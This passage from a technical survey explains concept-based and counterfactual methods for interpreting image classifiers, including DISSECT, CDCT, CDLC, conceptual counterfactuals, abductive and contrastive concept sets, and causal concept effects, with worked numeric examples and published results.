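- **Coloured shapes.** The correct answer was "yes" if the object was red or the floor was cyan. DISSECT found both routes, while an earlier method that they had adapted to produce two concepts found the same one twice.
- **Synthetic skin lesions.** Surgical markings were more common in the melanoma pictures. DISSECT found the markings as well as medically relevant signs such as asymmetry and uneven colour.
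- **Faces.** In the training pictures, everyone who smiled had blond hair or a fringe, and nobody else had either. One concept turned the hair blond and the other added a fringe.

On the faces, a separate classifier could identify which concept had produced an edit with 95.0% accuracy for DISSECT, compared with 18.7% for the adapted method. The researchers knew that the shapes and the faces each had two cues and asked for two concepts, which made these tests easier. Concepts that produce visibly different edits may also share a meaning. One could lighten the left side of the hair and another the right, and the guessing network would easily tell them apart. Ghandeharioun's team acknowledge that DISSECT may miss biases or return meaningless concepts, and they did not test the traversals with people.

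### From counterfactual trajectories to concepts

Diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in small steps, have largely replaced GANs for this task. A latent diffusion model works on a compressed version of the image, which saves computation. *Generating Counterfactual Trajectories with Latent Diffusion Models for Concept Discovery* (Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues, 2024) uses one in a three-step method called CDCT.

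First, CDCT adds some noise to a compressed version of the image and removes it in ten steps. At each step, the classifier's gradient pushes the image towards the target class. CDCT keeps the intermediate images, which form a trajectory from the original to the counterfactual. Second, it trains a variational autoencoder (VAE) on all the trajectories. The VAE compresses each image into a list of numbers, which training encourages to vary independently. Third, CDCT sets one number at a time to values from −3 to 3, rebuilds the image, and records the average change in the classifier's probability for the target class.

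The researchers explained a ResNet-50 that sorts skin lesions into eight diagnoses. They made trajectories from 23,868 training pictures to each of the seven other classes, which gave about 1.86 million images. On melanomas and ordinary moles, all of their counterfactuals changed the label, compared with 87% for DiME, an earlier diffusion method. Their images were also more realistic, with a Fréchet inception distance (a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones) of 13.4, compared with 60.8 for DiME.

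For melanoma, adjusting any of several numbers darkened the lesion and lightened the skin around it. Adjusting another added dark corners to the picture, and reversing that adjustment favoured the diagnosis of an ordinary mole. Dark corners come from the photography, not the lesion, so a doctor would want to know that they affect the diagnosis. Most of the concepts for the other classes changed the overall colour.

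CDCT changes only one number at a time, so it can miss concepts that need several to change together. Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Concept Directions from Diffusion-based Counterfactuals via Latent Clustering*, replaced the second and third steps with clustering. Their new method, CDLC, encodes each original and its counterfactual as z and z′, and scales the difference to length 1:

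u = (z′ − z) / ‖z′ − z‖

It then groups similar differences for each target class and uses the average of each group as a concept direction. If each image were described by two numbers, for example, differences of (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) would both be (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length 1, and would join the same group. Scaling keeps large edits from dominating, but gives a tiny and possibly meaningless edit as much influence as a large one.

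CDLC found concepts about 5.3 times faster than CDCT on the same skin pictures. CDLC's directions included a purplish centre for melanoma and blue-grey dots for basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer. Moving new pictures along the six directions shown raised the target class's probability in 70 to 85% of cases. This is a fairly weak test, because any increase counts as a success and a random direction might produce one about half the time. It also doesn't require the predicted label to change, although the paper's summary mentions reliably changing the classifier's predictions.

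### What edited images can show

Activation factorisation usually presents a concept as a set of crops. Crops work well for a peel texture or a wheel, but they show size and proportion poorly. Ten crops of cats' eyes do not show whether the classifier responds to the eyes themselves, their colour or the width of the pupils. Editing the image can widen the pupils step by step and show how the score changes. Edited images also show the whole object, including changes in outline that would not fit in a crop.

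By adding something missing from the picture, a counterfactual can also reveal its importance. The red wing spot was barely visible on the misclassified blackbird, so decomposing that picture's activations might have shown little trace of it.

These advantages may not make the classifier easier to understand. In the study by Sixt and colleagues, counterfactual images did not help people significantly more than a sorted grid of ordinary pictures. Edited images also don't show which layer or channels are responsible. StylEx, CDCT and CDLC describe their concepts by coordinates in a generator or autoencoder, and the classifier may have no single direction matching them.

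### When the generator supplies the concept

A generator learns which properties occur together in its training pictures. If blond people in those pictures usually wear make-up, the coordinate that lightens the hair may add make-up too. A viewer would probably notice the hair and name the concept "blond", even if the classifier had responded only to the make-up. Similarly, the change that added dark corners in CDCT raised the melanoma score, but it may also have altered something less obvious that was responsible.

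Generators can also leave concepts out. The ordinary GAN in the StylEx experiments could not generate the signs of retinal disease that the classifier used, so no search of its coordinates could have found them.

A high success rate does not rule out either problem. Varshney and colleagues found that their diffusion model could not draw skin lesions until they retrained it on medical pictures. Yet when they used the original model to edit existing pictures, every counterfactual changed the classifier's label. The classifier's gradient was evidently enough to change the prediction without much help from what the generator had learned about skin.

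Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that these methods use one black box to explain another. They tested a GAN and a diffusion model on brain scans and skin lesions. The GAN turned different pictures into nearly identical counterfactuals, which suggests that it had learned one standard way to change the classifier's decision. The diffusion model often changed far more than the lesion, and sometimes produced what looked like a different sample. Both models had little training data, with brain scans from 110 patients and 1,250 skin pictures.

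Their alternative needs no generator. Given a healthy picture, it finds the most similar picture that the classifier labels as diseased and identifies a minimal set of pixels that supports that label. It then shifts the pixels in a small area of the healthy picture towards the values of those pixels until the label changes. On the brain scans, 85% of attempts succeeded while staying within a fairly strict limit on visible change.

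The generator was meant to keep altered patches realistic. Without it, nothing in the method requires a patch to look like a tumour. The researchers say that it need not, because their aim is to audit the classifier. An odd grey patch that triggers a diagnosis is a useful finding for an audit, but it is less useful as a source of concepts because it may not correspond to anything a doctor could name.

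### How well current generators do

Bender and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals exploit quirks of one network. They trained a second network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights, and counted how many of the successful edits also changed the second network's prediction. An edit that relies on a real property, such as an open mouth, should usually change both predictions. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 that detects smiles. In the second version of the data, a copyright tag in the corner of the image was correlated with smiling.

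| Method | Label changed | Held on second network | Label changed, with tag | Held, with tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial counterfactuals | 99.0% | 98.0% | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| DiME | 100% | 91.0% | 88.5% | 12.4% |
| FastDiME | 100% | 78.0% | 57.5% | 14.8% |
| SCE | 81.0% | 92.6% | 94.0% | 100% |

All four methods use diffusion models. They did reasonably well on ordinary smiles, but with the tag, only about one in nine of DiME's attempts changed both networks' answers. The edits looked fairly realistic, so a person checking them by eye would have seen little sign of the failures.

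SCE, the researchers' own method, searches on a smoothed copy of the classifier, which makes it harder for the search to exploit small irregularities. It also prevents a second counterfactual from repeating the first and groups the edits across the whole dataset, much as CDLC does. The test favours SCE to some extent because it checks the edits on another imitation of the classifier. A simulated repair provides better support. In it, a program with access to the correct answers used the counterfactuals to improve the training data. Repair with SCE's counterfactuals removed 69.6% of the classifier's errors on pictures without the tag, compared with 3.0% with DiME's. However, SCE is unreliable on images of tissue samples, where it changed the label in only 53% of attempts.

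The newest methods reduce the effort of training a generator. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) uses a large pretrained image model and steers it with the classifier's gradients. This is convenient for everyday photographs, but CDCT's results on skin lesions are a reason to check what the model can draw before using it on specialised images. According to *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025), general image editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit keep changes more local than the older GAN tools did. Because these editors follow written instructions, they are better suited to testing a concept that someone has already named than to finding a new one.

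Even a better picture can show a change that does not reflect the classifier. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) sets three conditions for a faithful counterfactual: it is realistic, very similar images also receive the new label, and the edit follows the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive. None of these can be checked directly for real photographs, so the paper uses indirect checks such as the second-network test. Repeating the search with a separately trained generator would be another useful check. If dark corners appeared with both generators, they would be less likely to be an artifact of either one, although two generators trained on the same pictures could share a bias.

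## Changing concepts to test what drives a prediction

When people look for concepts in counterfactual images, they have to name each change after the generator has made it. Other methods start with a list of named concepts and look for the ones that would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. These methods can change a concept in the image or in the network's activations, and the two approaches do not always lead to the same conclusion.

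### Concepts that would correct an error

*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) applies this idea to pictures that a network has misclassified. The method searches for a few concepts that would correct the answer if the picture had more or less of them. For example, if a network mistakes a zebra for an African hunting dog, the explanation might be that the picture needs more "stripes" and fewer "polka dots".

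The method starts with a bank of 170 concepts, which include objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur. The researchers train a CAV for each concept, usually on 100 pictures that show it and 100 that do not. They keep the 168 concepts whose linear classifiers are at least 70% accurate on new pictures. For a misclassified picture x with the correct class y, they then search for the amounts w that

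minimise loss(y, g(h(x) + Σ w(i) c(i))) + α Σ |w(i)| + β ‖w‖

Here c(i) is the scaled CAV for concept i, and w(i) is the amount of it to add, or to remove if w(i) is negative. The loss is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The other two terms penalize large values of w(i) and push most of them towards zero, so the explanation includes only a few concepts.

To keep the amounts realistic, the method adds only concepts that the picture lacks, removes only those it contains, and can't push a concept beyond the strongest example on record. Suppose a picture scores −1 for snow, where any score above 0 counts as snow, and the highest score on record is 4. One unit of snow is then 4, so w can be at most (4 + 1) / 4 = 1.25.

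The first limit matters when a network has learned two cues. The researchers trained a network on images of 50 dogs with water and 50 dogs with beds. When it misclassified a dog that was already in water, a simpler version of the method without the limits still recommended adding water. The limits lowered the score for water, leaving "bed" as the more plausible explanation.

The accuracy test used 20 networks, each trained to recognise five kinds of animal, with a different false cue planted in its training pictures. For one network, every training picture of a dog also showed snow. The test used 50 pictures per network that lacked the cue and that the network got wrong, and checked whether the cue was among the three highest-ranked concepts.

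| Method | Planted cue in the top three | Median rank of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual counterfactuals | 95% | 1.85 |
| The same, one concept at a time | 91% | 2.00 |
| CoCoX, an earlier method | 73% | 4.63 |
| Conceptual counterfactuals on a network with no planted cue | 4% | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 2% | 82.65 |
| Sensitivity to each CAV | 0.3% | 76.5 |

The fourth row is a valuable control because it shows that the scores depend on what the network learned, not only on the test pictures. The last row is harder to believe, because a drop from 91% to 0.3% is very large given that the one-at-a-time version also moves along single CAVs. Abid and colleagues point out that these sensitivities were never meant to explain single pictures.

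Testing concepts together improved the result only slightly, probably because each network had one dominant cue and because the nudge comes just before the final weighted sum. At that layer, a unit of snow changes each logit by the same amount in every picture. The test differs between pictures mainly in which class the correct one has to outscore and which concepts the limits rule out.

The concept bank also always included the cue, except when the researchers removed it. The method then returned concepts that resembled the cue or often occurred with it. These can help someone who suspects that the bank is missing a concept, but it would be easy to mistake them for a complete answer.

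The method was also tested on two medical networks. One sorted photographs into 114 skin conditions and was only 20% accurate. Its training pictures of allergic contact dermatitis included 259 of the lightest skin tones and 24 of dark skin. The method listed "dark skin type" among the three most harmful concepts for 23 of the 24 dark-skin test pictures of this condition that the network misclassified. The other network detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and was trained only on frontal views. The method ranked "lateral view" as the most harmful concept for all 150 side views that this network misclassified.

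Both findings make sense given the training data. It would help to know how often the same concepts come up for dark-skin pictures and side views that the networks classify *correctly*. If "lateral view" ranked first for those too, the concept would describe the picture without explaining the error.

### Fault-lines between two classes

CoCoX, the third-best method in the table, explains predictions with fault-lines. In *CX-ToM*, Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021) define a fault-line as a minimal set of concepts to add to a picture, remove from it, or both, to change the network's prediction to another specified class. Adding stripes changes "dog" to "thylacine", an extinct striped marsupial, and removing bumps changes "toad" to "frog". Changing "goat" to "sheep" requires adding wool and removing the beard and horns.

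A fault-line depends on the second class, so a goat picture has a different fault-line for "sheep" than for "dog". ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, too many for anyone to read through. CX-ToM chooses a pair during a dialogue, based on an estimate of what the user already understands. For a picture of a woman, it shows the fault-line between "woman" and "man" to a user who trusts the network to recognise people, and the one between "woman" and "deer" to a user who doubts that it can.

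Akula and colleagues evaluate the dialogue by "justified trust", which measures whether users know when to rely on the network. Suppose the network is right on 80 pictures and wrong on 20. If a user expects it to be right on 60 of the 80 and wrong on 5 of the 20, justified positive trust is 75% and justified negative trust is 25%. This user trusts the network too readily, which an average trust rating would not reveal. They report that their explanations outperformed heatmaps and pixel-level counterfactuals on trust and user satisfaction.

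An image can have several fault-lines, and CX-ToM picks the one it estimates will be most useful. Showing only one suits a conversation, but in an audit it may hide a second way the network could reach the same answer.

### Sets of concepts that keep or flip a prediction

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, try to list all the alternatives. They use two kinds of set:

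- An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set. The prediction stays the same if the network keeps these concepts and loses all the others.
- A contrastive explanation is a minimal flipping set. The prediction changes if the network loses these concepts and keeps the others.

"Minimal" means that no concept in the set is superfluous, so two minimal sets can differ in size.

Suppose a network answers "zebra" if it detects stripes and at least one of two other things, a mane or legs. A picture shows all three. There are eight ways to keep or remove them:

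| Concepts kept | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Stripes, mane, legs | zebra |
| Stripes, mane | zebra |
| Stripes, legs | zebra |
| Mane, legs | something else |
| Stripes | something else |
| Mane | something else |
| Legs | something else |
| None | something else |

The minimal sufficient sets are {stripes, mane} and {stripes, legs}. The full set is also sufficient but not minimal, since removing either the mane or the legs leaves a sufficient set. The minimal flipping sets are {stripes} and {mane, legs}. If the concepts were removed one at a time, only removing the stripes would change the prediction, so the mane and legs would seem irrelevant. Occlusion had the same problem with the tyres and logo of the police van.

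The two kinds of set constrain each other. Every sufficient set shares at least one concept with every flipping set, because otherwise removing the flipping set would leave a sufficient set intact and the prediction could not change. One of the paper's algorithms uses this to avoid testing every combination. In the zebra example, it could run like this:

1. Keep nothing. The prediction changes, so removing all three concepts flips it. Put concepts back for as long as the prediction stays flipped, which leaves {stripes} as a minimal flipping set.
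2. Any sufficient set must now include stripes, so keep only those. The prediction still changes, which gives {mane, legs} as the other flipping set.
3. A sufficient set must now contain stripes and either the mane or the legs. Keep {stripes, mane}. The network answers "zebra", so this set is sufficient.
4. Keep {stripes, legs}, which is sufficient too. No other candidate is left, so the list is complete.

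The shortcut assumes monotonicity, meaning that restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. Under this assumption, one run of the head is enough to test whether a set of concepts is sufficient, rather than having to check that the prediction stays the same for every combination of the remaining concepts. Canizales and colleagues report evidence that the assumption holds for their networks, but it can't hold everywhere. If grass counts strongly against "zebra", stripes and a mane may be enough for that prediction without grass but not with it.

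The experiments used 150 to 300 concepts per network, too many for even the shortcut to produce a full list. The researchers limited one algorithm to sets of at most two concepts and another to 250 rounds. A third checked whether the sets found for individual pictures also worked for other pictures with the same kind of prediction.

One method gets its concepts from text. CLIP turns captions that mention a harbour, for example, into a direction in its activation space, and a linear map translates the classifier's activations into that space. The method removes the concept there, a second map translates the result back, and the classifier's head makes a new prediction. The method needs no labelled images, but any error in the two maps affects the explanation.

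Choosing how to remove a concept is difficult because, when two concepts overlap, the analyst has to either distort the remaining activations or change the other concept's score. One method sets the scores of unwanted concepts to zero and keeps all other scores fixed. Suppose the activations are (3, 2), and the directions for "boat" and "water" are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The scores, which are dot products, are 3 for boat and 3.4 for water. Setting the boat score to zero and keeping the water score at 3.4 gives activations of (0, 4.25), which more than doubles the second channel even though nothing was added to the picture. Deleting the boat component instead gives (0, 2), which lowers the water score to 1.6.

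A concept's score can also be negative. Removing the concept then raises its score to zero, which is closer to adding the concept than to taking it away. The paper marks each concept with its sign, which readers need to interpret the explanation correctly. In one explanation for ship images, "bay" has a plus and "countryside" has a minus, meaning that the prediction changes if the picture becomes less like a bay and more like countryside.

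A single image could have hundreds or thousands of explanations, but for most groups of images, such as all the trucks that a network misclassified, ten or fewer sets of concepts together covered every image. Sets of one or two concepts tended to cover more images than longer ones. Some of the common sets were odd. Images of annual crops had the sufficient sets {fairy} and {coal}, and one explanation for ships combined "boat", "sea", "wreck" and "sausage". The networks may depend on something that resembles a sausage, but a poor translation between the two activation spaces is at least as likely. The researchers suggest poor translation as a reason why one type of network, VGG-19, had the least plausible explanations.

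### Editing images through chosen concepts

Methods can edit the image as well as the activations. Concept-guided editing restricts a diffusion model to a few concepts, so the viewer knows what the edit was meant to change. Although these methods seem similar, they do not all explain the same classifier.

In *CoLa-DCE*, Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid (2024) explain a separately trained classifier, treating each channel at a chosen layer as a concept. They find the reference picture that the classifier represents most similarly to the input but labels differently, and use that label as the target class. They then select the channels with the largest gradients for that class, set the gradients of the others to zero, and use the remaining gradients to steer the diffusion model. An optional mask restricts each concept to one part of the picture.

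In one example, a VGG-16 misclassified a brambling as a junco. The edited picture and the example images for each channel suggested that the bird lacked an orange chest and a grey-blue head. The researchers treat the photograph as a rare case that the training data covered poorly.

Restricting the gradient makes it harder to change the label. With 20 channels, edits succeeded 82% of the time for VGG-16 and 85% for ResNet-18, compared with about 96% for both when the edits used the full gradient and the same targets. With only ten channels, the success rate for VGG-16 was still above 75%. The researchers conclude that the restricted edits change less of the image, but the evidence is mixed. The Fréchet inception distance between the originals and the edits fell slightly for both networks, while the average change in the pixels rose by about 12%.

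The channels in the explanation may not be the whole reason for the new label either. For the last 50 diffusion steps, Motzkus and colleagues lift the restriction and use the full gradient again, because this raises the success rate without visibly changing the content. This could introduce adversarial changes, but the researchers argue that these are unlikely to remain, because the diffusion model has its own representation of each class and the edit follows only the part of the classifier's gradient that agrees with it. As a result, the edit may also leave out a cue that the classifier uses but the diffusion model does not associate with the class.

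*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the concepts into the generator. Its method, C-VCE, places a concept bottleneck in the middle of the diffusion model, where it predicts attributes such as "smiling" or "young". To make a counterfactual, the user changes one of these attributes, and the model redraws the face to match. A mask keeps the regions that matter less to the concept close to the original.

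The method was tested on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes. When it was used to add a smile, a separate classifier recognised the smile in 97.9% of the edited faces, compared with 99.8% for an earlier method, but the average change to the pixels was 31% smaller.

The bottleneck that controls these edits is part of the generator, so the pictures show what the generator associates with a smile. The separate classifier mainly measures whether the edits worked, though the paper's overview also mentions an external classifier as the source of the mask. To explain another classifier, someone would have to run the original and edited faces through it and compare the scores.

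C-VCE may be a poor tool for testing what drives a prediction when two attributes usually occur together. When the researchers tried to add beards to women, a rare combination in CelebA, the earlier method produced a face that the classifier recognised as bearded 74.8% of the time, often with obvious artefacts, while C-VCE did so only 1.3% of the time. Oueslati and colleagues see this as respect for the training data, and it does keep the images plausible. But if a classifier has learned from data in which only men have beards, testing whether it uses the beard or the rest of the face requires images that separate the two, which C-VCE rarely produced in this experiment.

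*Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) presents UnCLE, a method that explains any existing model using only its outputs. UnCLE detects the objects in a picture, uses a diffusion model to produce versions without some of them, and records the classifier's output for each version. It then fits a simple model to these results, which serves as the explanation. Linear regression gives each object a score, while other algorithms return sufficient conditions or counterfactuals. These are similar to the sets in the zebra example, but finding them doesn't require access to activations.

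An object detector found that 98.1% of the edited pictures contained the right objects. This check would not show whether removing a child from a street scene had also changed the truck behind the child. It also covers only whole objects, so it does not test edits to textures or shapes.

### The direction that detects a concept may not add it

Methods that work on activations need a direction for each concept, and the best choice depends on its purpose. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, distinguish between a decoding direction, which detects a concept in the activations, and an encoding direction, along which the network writes it. They start from a simple model of the activations at one position:

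x = α s + β d

Here s is the direction in which the network encodes the concept, and α is how strongly the concept is present. The distractor direction d represents everything else that varies, and β is its strength. A good detector w must respond to the concept but not to the distractor, so w · s = 1 and w · d = 0, but w need not point in the same direction as s.

A case with cars and driveways shows the difference. Suppose a layer has two channels, a car writes (1, 1) and a driveway writes (0, 1). A picture with 2 units of car and 3 of driveway has the activations

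2 × (1, 1) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 5)

The second channel mixes car and driveway, so the best car detector uses only the first. Its direction is (1, 0), and it correctly returns 2. But moving one unit along that direction to add car changes the activations to (3, 5), which the network would produce for 3 units of car and 2 of driveway. This adds one unit of car but also removes some driveway. Moving along (1, 1) instead gives (3, 6), which is one more unit of car and the same amount of driveway.

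The mistake can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the class "tractor" has weights (1, −1). A car then adds 1 − 1 = 0 to the tractor logit, and a driveway lowers it by 1. A nudge along the detector's direction raises the logit by 1, so "car" would seem to support "tractor", but the logit rises because the nudge also removes the driveway.

If a detector's output z is available for many pictures, the writing direction can be estimated as

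s ≈ cov(x, z) / var(z)

This is the average change in each channel when the detector's output rises by one. If z is a yes-or-no label, the formula gives the difference of averages that Pahde's team recommended for CAVs. The formula works in the example only if cars and driveways occur independently. If each unit of car usually comes with half a unit of driveway, the estimate is (1, 1.5), and adding a unit of "car" also adds half a unit of driveway.

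Doumanoglou and colleagues learn both a detecting direction and a writing direction for each concept, without labels. To explain a prediction, they use the detecting direction to measure where and how strongly the concept appears, and the writing direction to measure its effect on the class. They report that their method recovers the true pairs of directions in synthetic data and often finds more interpretable concepts than PCA or NMF in real networks.

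Conceptual counterfactuals can be affected by the driveway error because Abid's team add concepts along CAVs from linear classifiers. The method scored highly at finding planted cues, which suggests that the error did little harm in that test. It could matter more with subtler cues, and an easy check would be to repeat the analysis using differences of averages instead of the classifiers' CAVs.

### When a correlated concept looks like a cause

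Concepts can be entangled in the pictures as well as in the activations. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a concept's effect by comparing two imaginary versions of every picture, one with the concept and one without:

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

E is the average over pictures, and f(x) is the classifier's output. The notation do(C = 1), from causal inference, means adding the concept and changing nothing else. Without the "do", the score would be correlational, based on comparing pictures that happen to contain the concept with those that don't.

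Suppose grass has no effect on a cow classifier's predictions. The classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 if the picture contains a cow and 0.1 if it doesn't. Among 100 test pictures, 50 show grass, and cows are more common in these than in the other 50.

| | Pictures with a cow | Pictures without a cow | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 40 | 10 | 0.74 |
| No grass | 10 | 40 | 0.26 |

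The correlational score for grass is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, which looks like a strong effect. The causal effect is the average output after adding grass to all 100 pictures minus the average output after removing it from all of them. Half of the pictures contain a cow in both cases, so both averages are 0.5 and the effect is zero. If the classifier instead added 0.05 to the probability whenever grass was present, the causal effect would be 0.05 and the correlational score would be 0.53.

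The researchers tested this with pictures of a single red or green bar, whose orientation determined the class. They could redraw any bar in the other colour, so they knew the true causal effect of colour. They also estimated the effect with a variational autoencoder, which generated pairs of pictures that differed only in colour.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | Estimate from generated pairs | Correlational score | TCAV |
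|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the correlation was mild, the network did not use colour, but both of the simpler scores suggested that colour mattered. In another case, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. TCAV gave colour the maximum score of 1.0, even though changing it had no effect on the output.

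The TCAV column isn't directly comparable with the others because its neutral value is 0.5. Its high scores probably come from entanglement, as with the red triangles. If most of the green bars are vertical, the CAV for "green" points partly towards "vertical", which the network certainly uses.

For real photographs, nobody can calculate the true effect, and the generator may fail to keep the concepts separate. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. The measured effect of the class label should be large, and that of a meaningless label assigned at random should be close to zero. On coloured digits, the class label's effect was 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2, and the random label's was 0.003. They say that passing does not prove an estimate right, but failing suggests that it is badly wrong.

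The measured effect also depends on how the pictures are made. A second version of the method edits real pictures instead of generating both pictures in each pair. It gave about half the true effect in two tests, with 0.30 instead of 0.58 for the bars and 0.345 instead of 0.694 for an object pasted into bathroom scenes, possibly because it compares an original picture with a redrawn one, so the result includes any effect of the redrawing. On celebrity faces, this version came closest to the reference value, but that value came from another generator, StarGAN, and was not a known true effect.

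### Adding a causal model of the concepts

CaCE changes one concept and holds the others fixed, which can be unrealistic, since someone who grows older may also go grey or start to wear glasses. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a causal model of how the concepts influence one another. The framework combines this model with the classifier and a generator that turns a list of concepts into a picture.

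Their main score, the probability of sufficiency, is the probability that adding a concept to a picture that lacks it would switch the classifier from one given answer to the other. If a classifier labels 100 people without grey hair as young, and turning their hair grey changes the label for 32 of them, the score is 0.32. Unlike CaCE, this score ignores changes in probability that don't switch the predicted class. If a person's probability of "young" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, that adds 0.3 to the total that CaCE averages but doesn't count towards the probability of sufficiency.

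For a real classifier of young and old faces in CelebA, the probability was 0.318 for grey hair and 0.002 for glasses. The effect of grey hair was much stronger for men (0.580) than for women (0.181). This difference, which an overall average would have hidden, could point to a bias in the classifier. However, the researchers acknowledge that their generator produced grey-haired faces of poorer quality, which may have contributed to the label changes.

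The causal model matters when one concept influences another. A test of a second classifier, which rated faces as attractive or not, added make-up to images of young women without it. In the causal model, make-up also affects whether a nose looks pointed and eyebrows look arched. The probability of sufficiency was 0.410 when the nose and eyebrows could change too, and 0.353 when only the make-up changed. Both numbers are valid, but the lower one is for make-up as an isolated visual property, while the higher one is for what would happen to a person who put it on.

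More than one version of such a model can fit the data and the assumed causal links. Across all of these versions, the answer for make-up ranged from 0.401 to 0.442. That range is narrow, but it was calculated on the assumption that the links are correct. The researchers decided which concepts influence which by combining statistics with a language model's judgement. They acknowledge that one link, from gender to smiling, may only reflect how people selected the photographs.

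Bjøru and colleagues also compared their scores with TCAV. For women whom the classifier had rated unattractive, arched eyebrows had a TCAV score of 0.995, but adding them changed the label with a probability of only 0.034. The researchers suspect that the CAV picked up other properties that occur with arched eyebrows. A simpler possibility is that arched eyebrows raised almost every logit by a tiny amount. Both scores would then be correct, because TCAV ignores the size of an effect.

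### Nudging, removing and editing

These methods change a concept in three ways, and each way measures something different.

| Intervention | What it measures | How it can leave the range of real data |
|---|---|---|
| Nudging the activations | The response to slightly more or less of a direction | A large step, or several moderate ones together, gives activations that no picture would produce |
| Removing a concept from the activations | The dependence on the concept when nothing takes its place | The remaining activations describe an impossible object |
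| Editing the image | The response to a visible change and to anything else the edit alters | The picture contains artefacts or a very unlikely combination |

Different ways of changing a concept can change the logit by different amounts, as the zebra crop from the earlier sections shows. Its activations are (4, 2, 1), the class weights are (1, 0.5, −0.2), and the logit is 4.8 before adding the constant. Adding 0.1 units of stripes, (0.2, 0.1, 0), to the activations raises the logit by 0.25. Removing both units of stripes leaves (0, 0, 1) and lowers the logit by 5.0. An image editor has to replace the coat with something else, perhaps plain brown fur. If brown fur adds (0.5, 0, 0.5), the new activations are (0.5, 0, 1.5) and the logit falls by 4.6 instead of 5.0.

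In this example the head is a weighted sum, so the effect of the nudge predicts the effect of removal exactly. Removing two units of stripes is a change 20 times as large as the 0.1-unit nudge, so its effect is 20 × 0.25 = 5.0. At an earlier layer, the slope at one point may poorly predict the effect of a larger change, as it did for the police van.

Abid's method keeps each concept within the range found in real pictures, but it can still combine realistic levels of snow and beach sand in a mix that no photograph contains. Removing concepts carries a greater risk of unrealistic combinations, because it may take out dozens at once. To test whether a small set of concepts is sufficient, Canizales's team remove everything else in a vocabulary of up to 300, and the head may never have received anything like the result. In VGG-19, one removal method often changed the prediction just by rebuilding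 the activations, before it had removed any concepts, so the team stopped using it there. Measuring how far the altered activations are from the nearest real ones, as Fel's team did for rebuilt activations, would show how serious the problem is in a given case.

Editing the image avoids this problem because the network computes every activation from an actual picture. But it introduces the generator's flaws, such as drawing grey hair poorly or tending not to draw bearded women.

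Using two of the methods on the same concept is useful because they tend to fail for different reasons. If nudging towards "snow" raises the score for "dog" but painting snow into the picture does not, the direction may contain more than snow, as with the car and the driveway. If painting snow changes the label but nudging has no effect, the edit may have altered something else, or the network may represent snow in a way that a single direction does not capture. Checking the concept's coefficient in the edited picture helps to distinguish these cases. If it has barely changed, the edit did not add what the direction measures.
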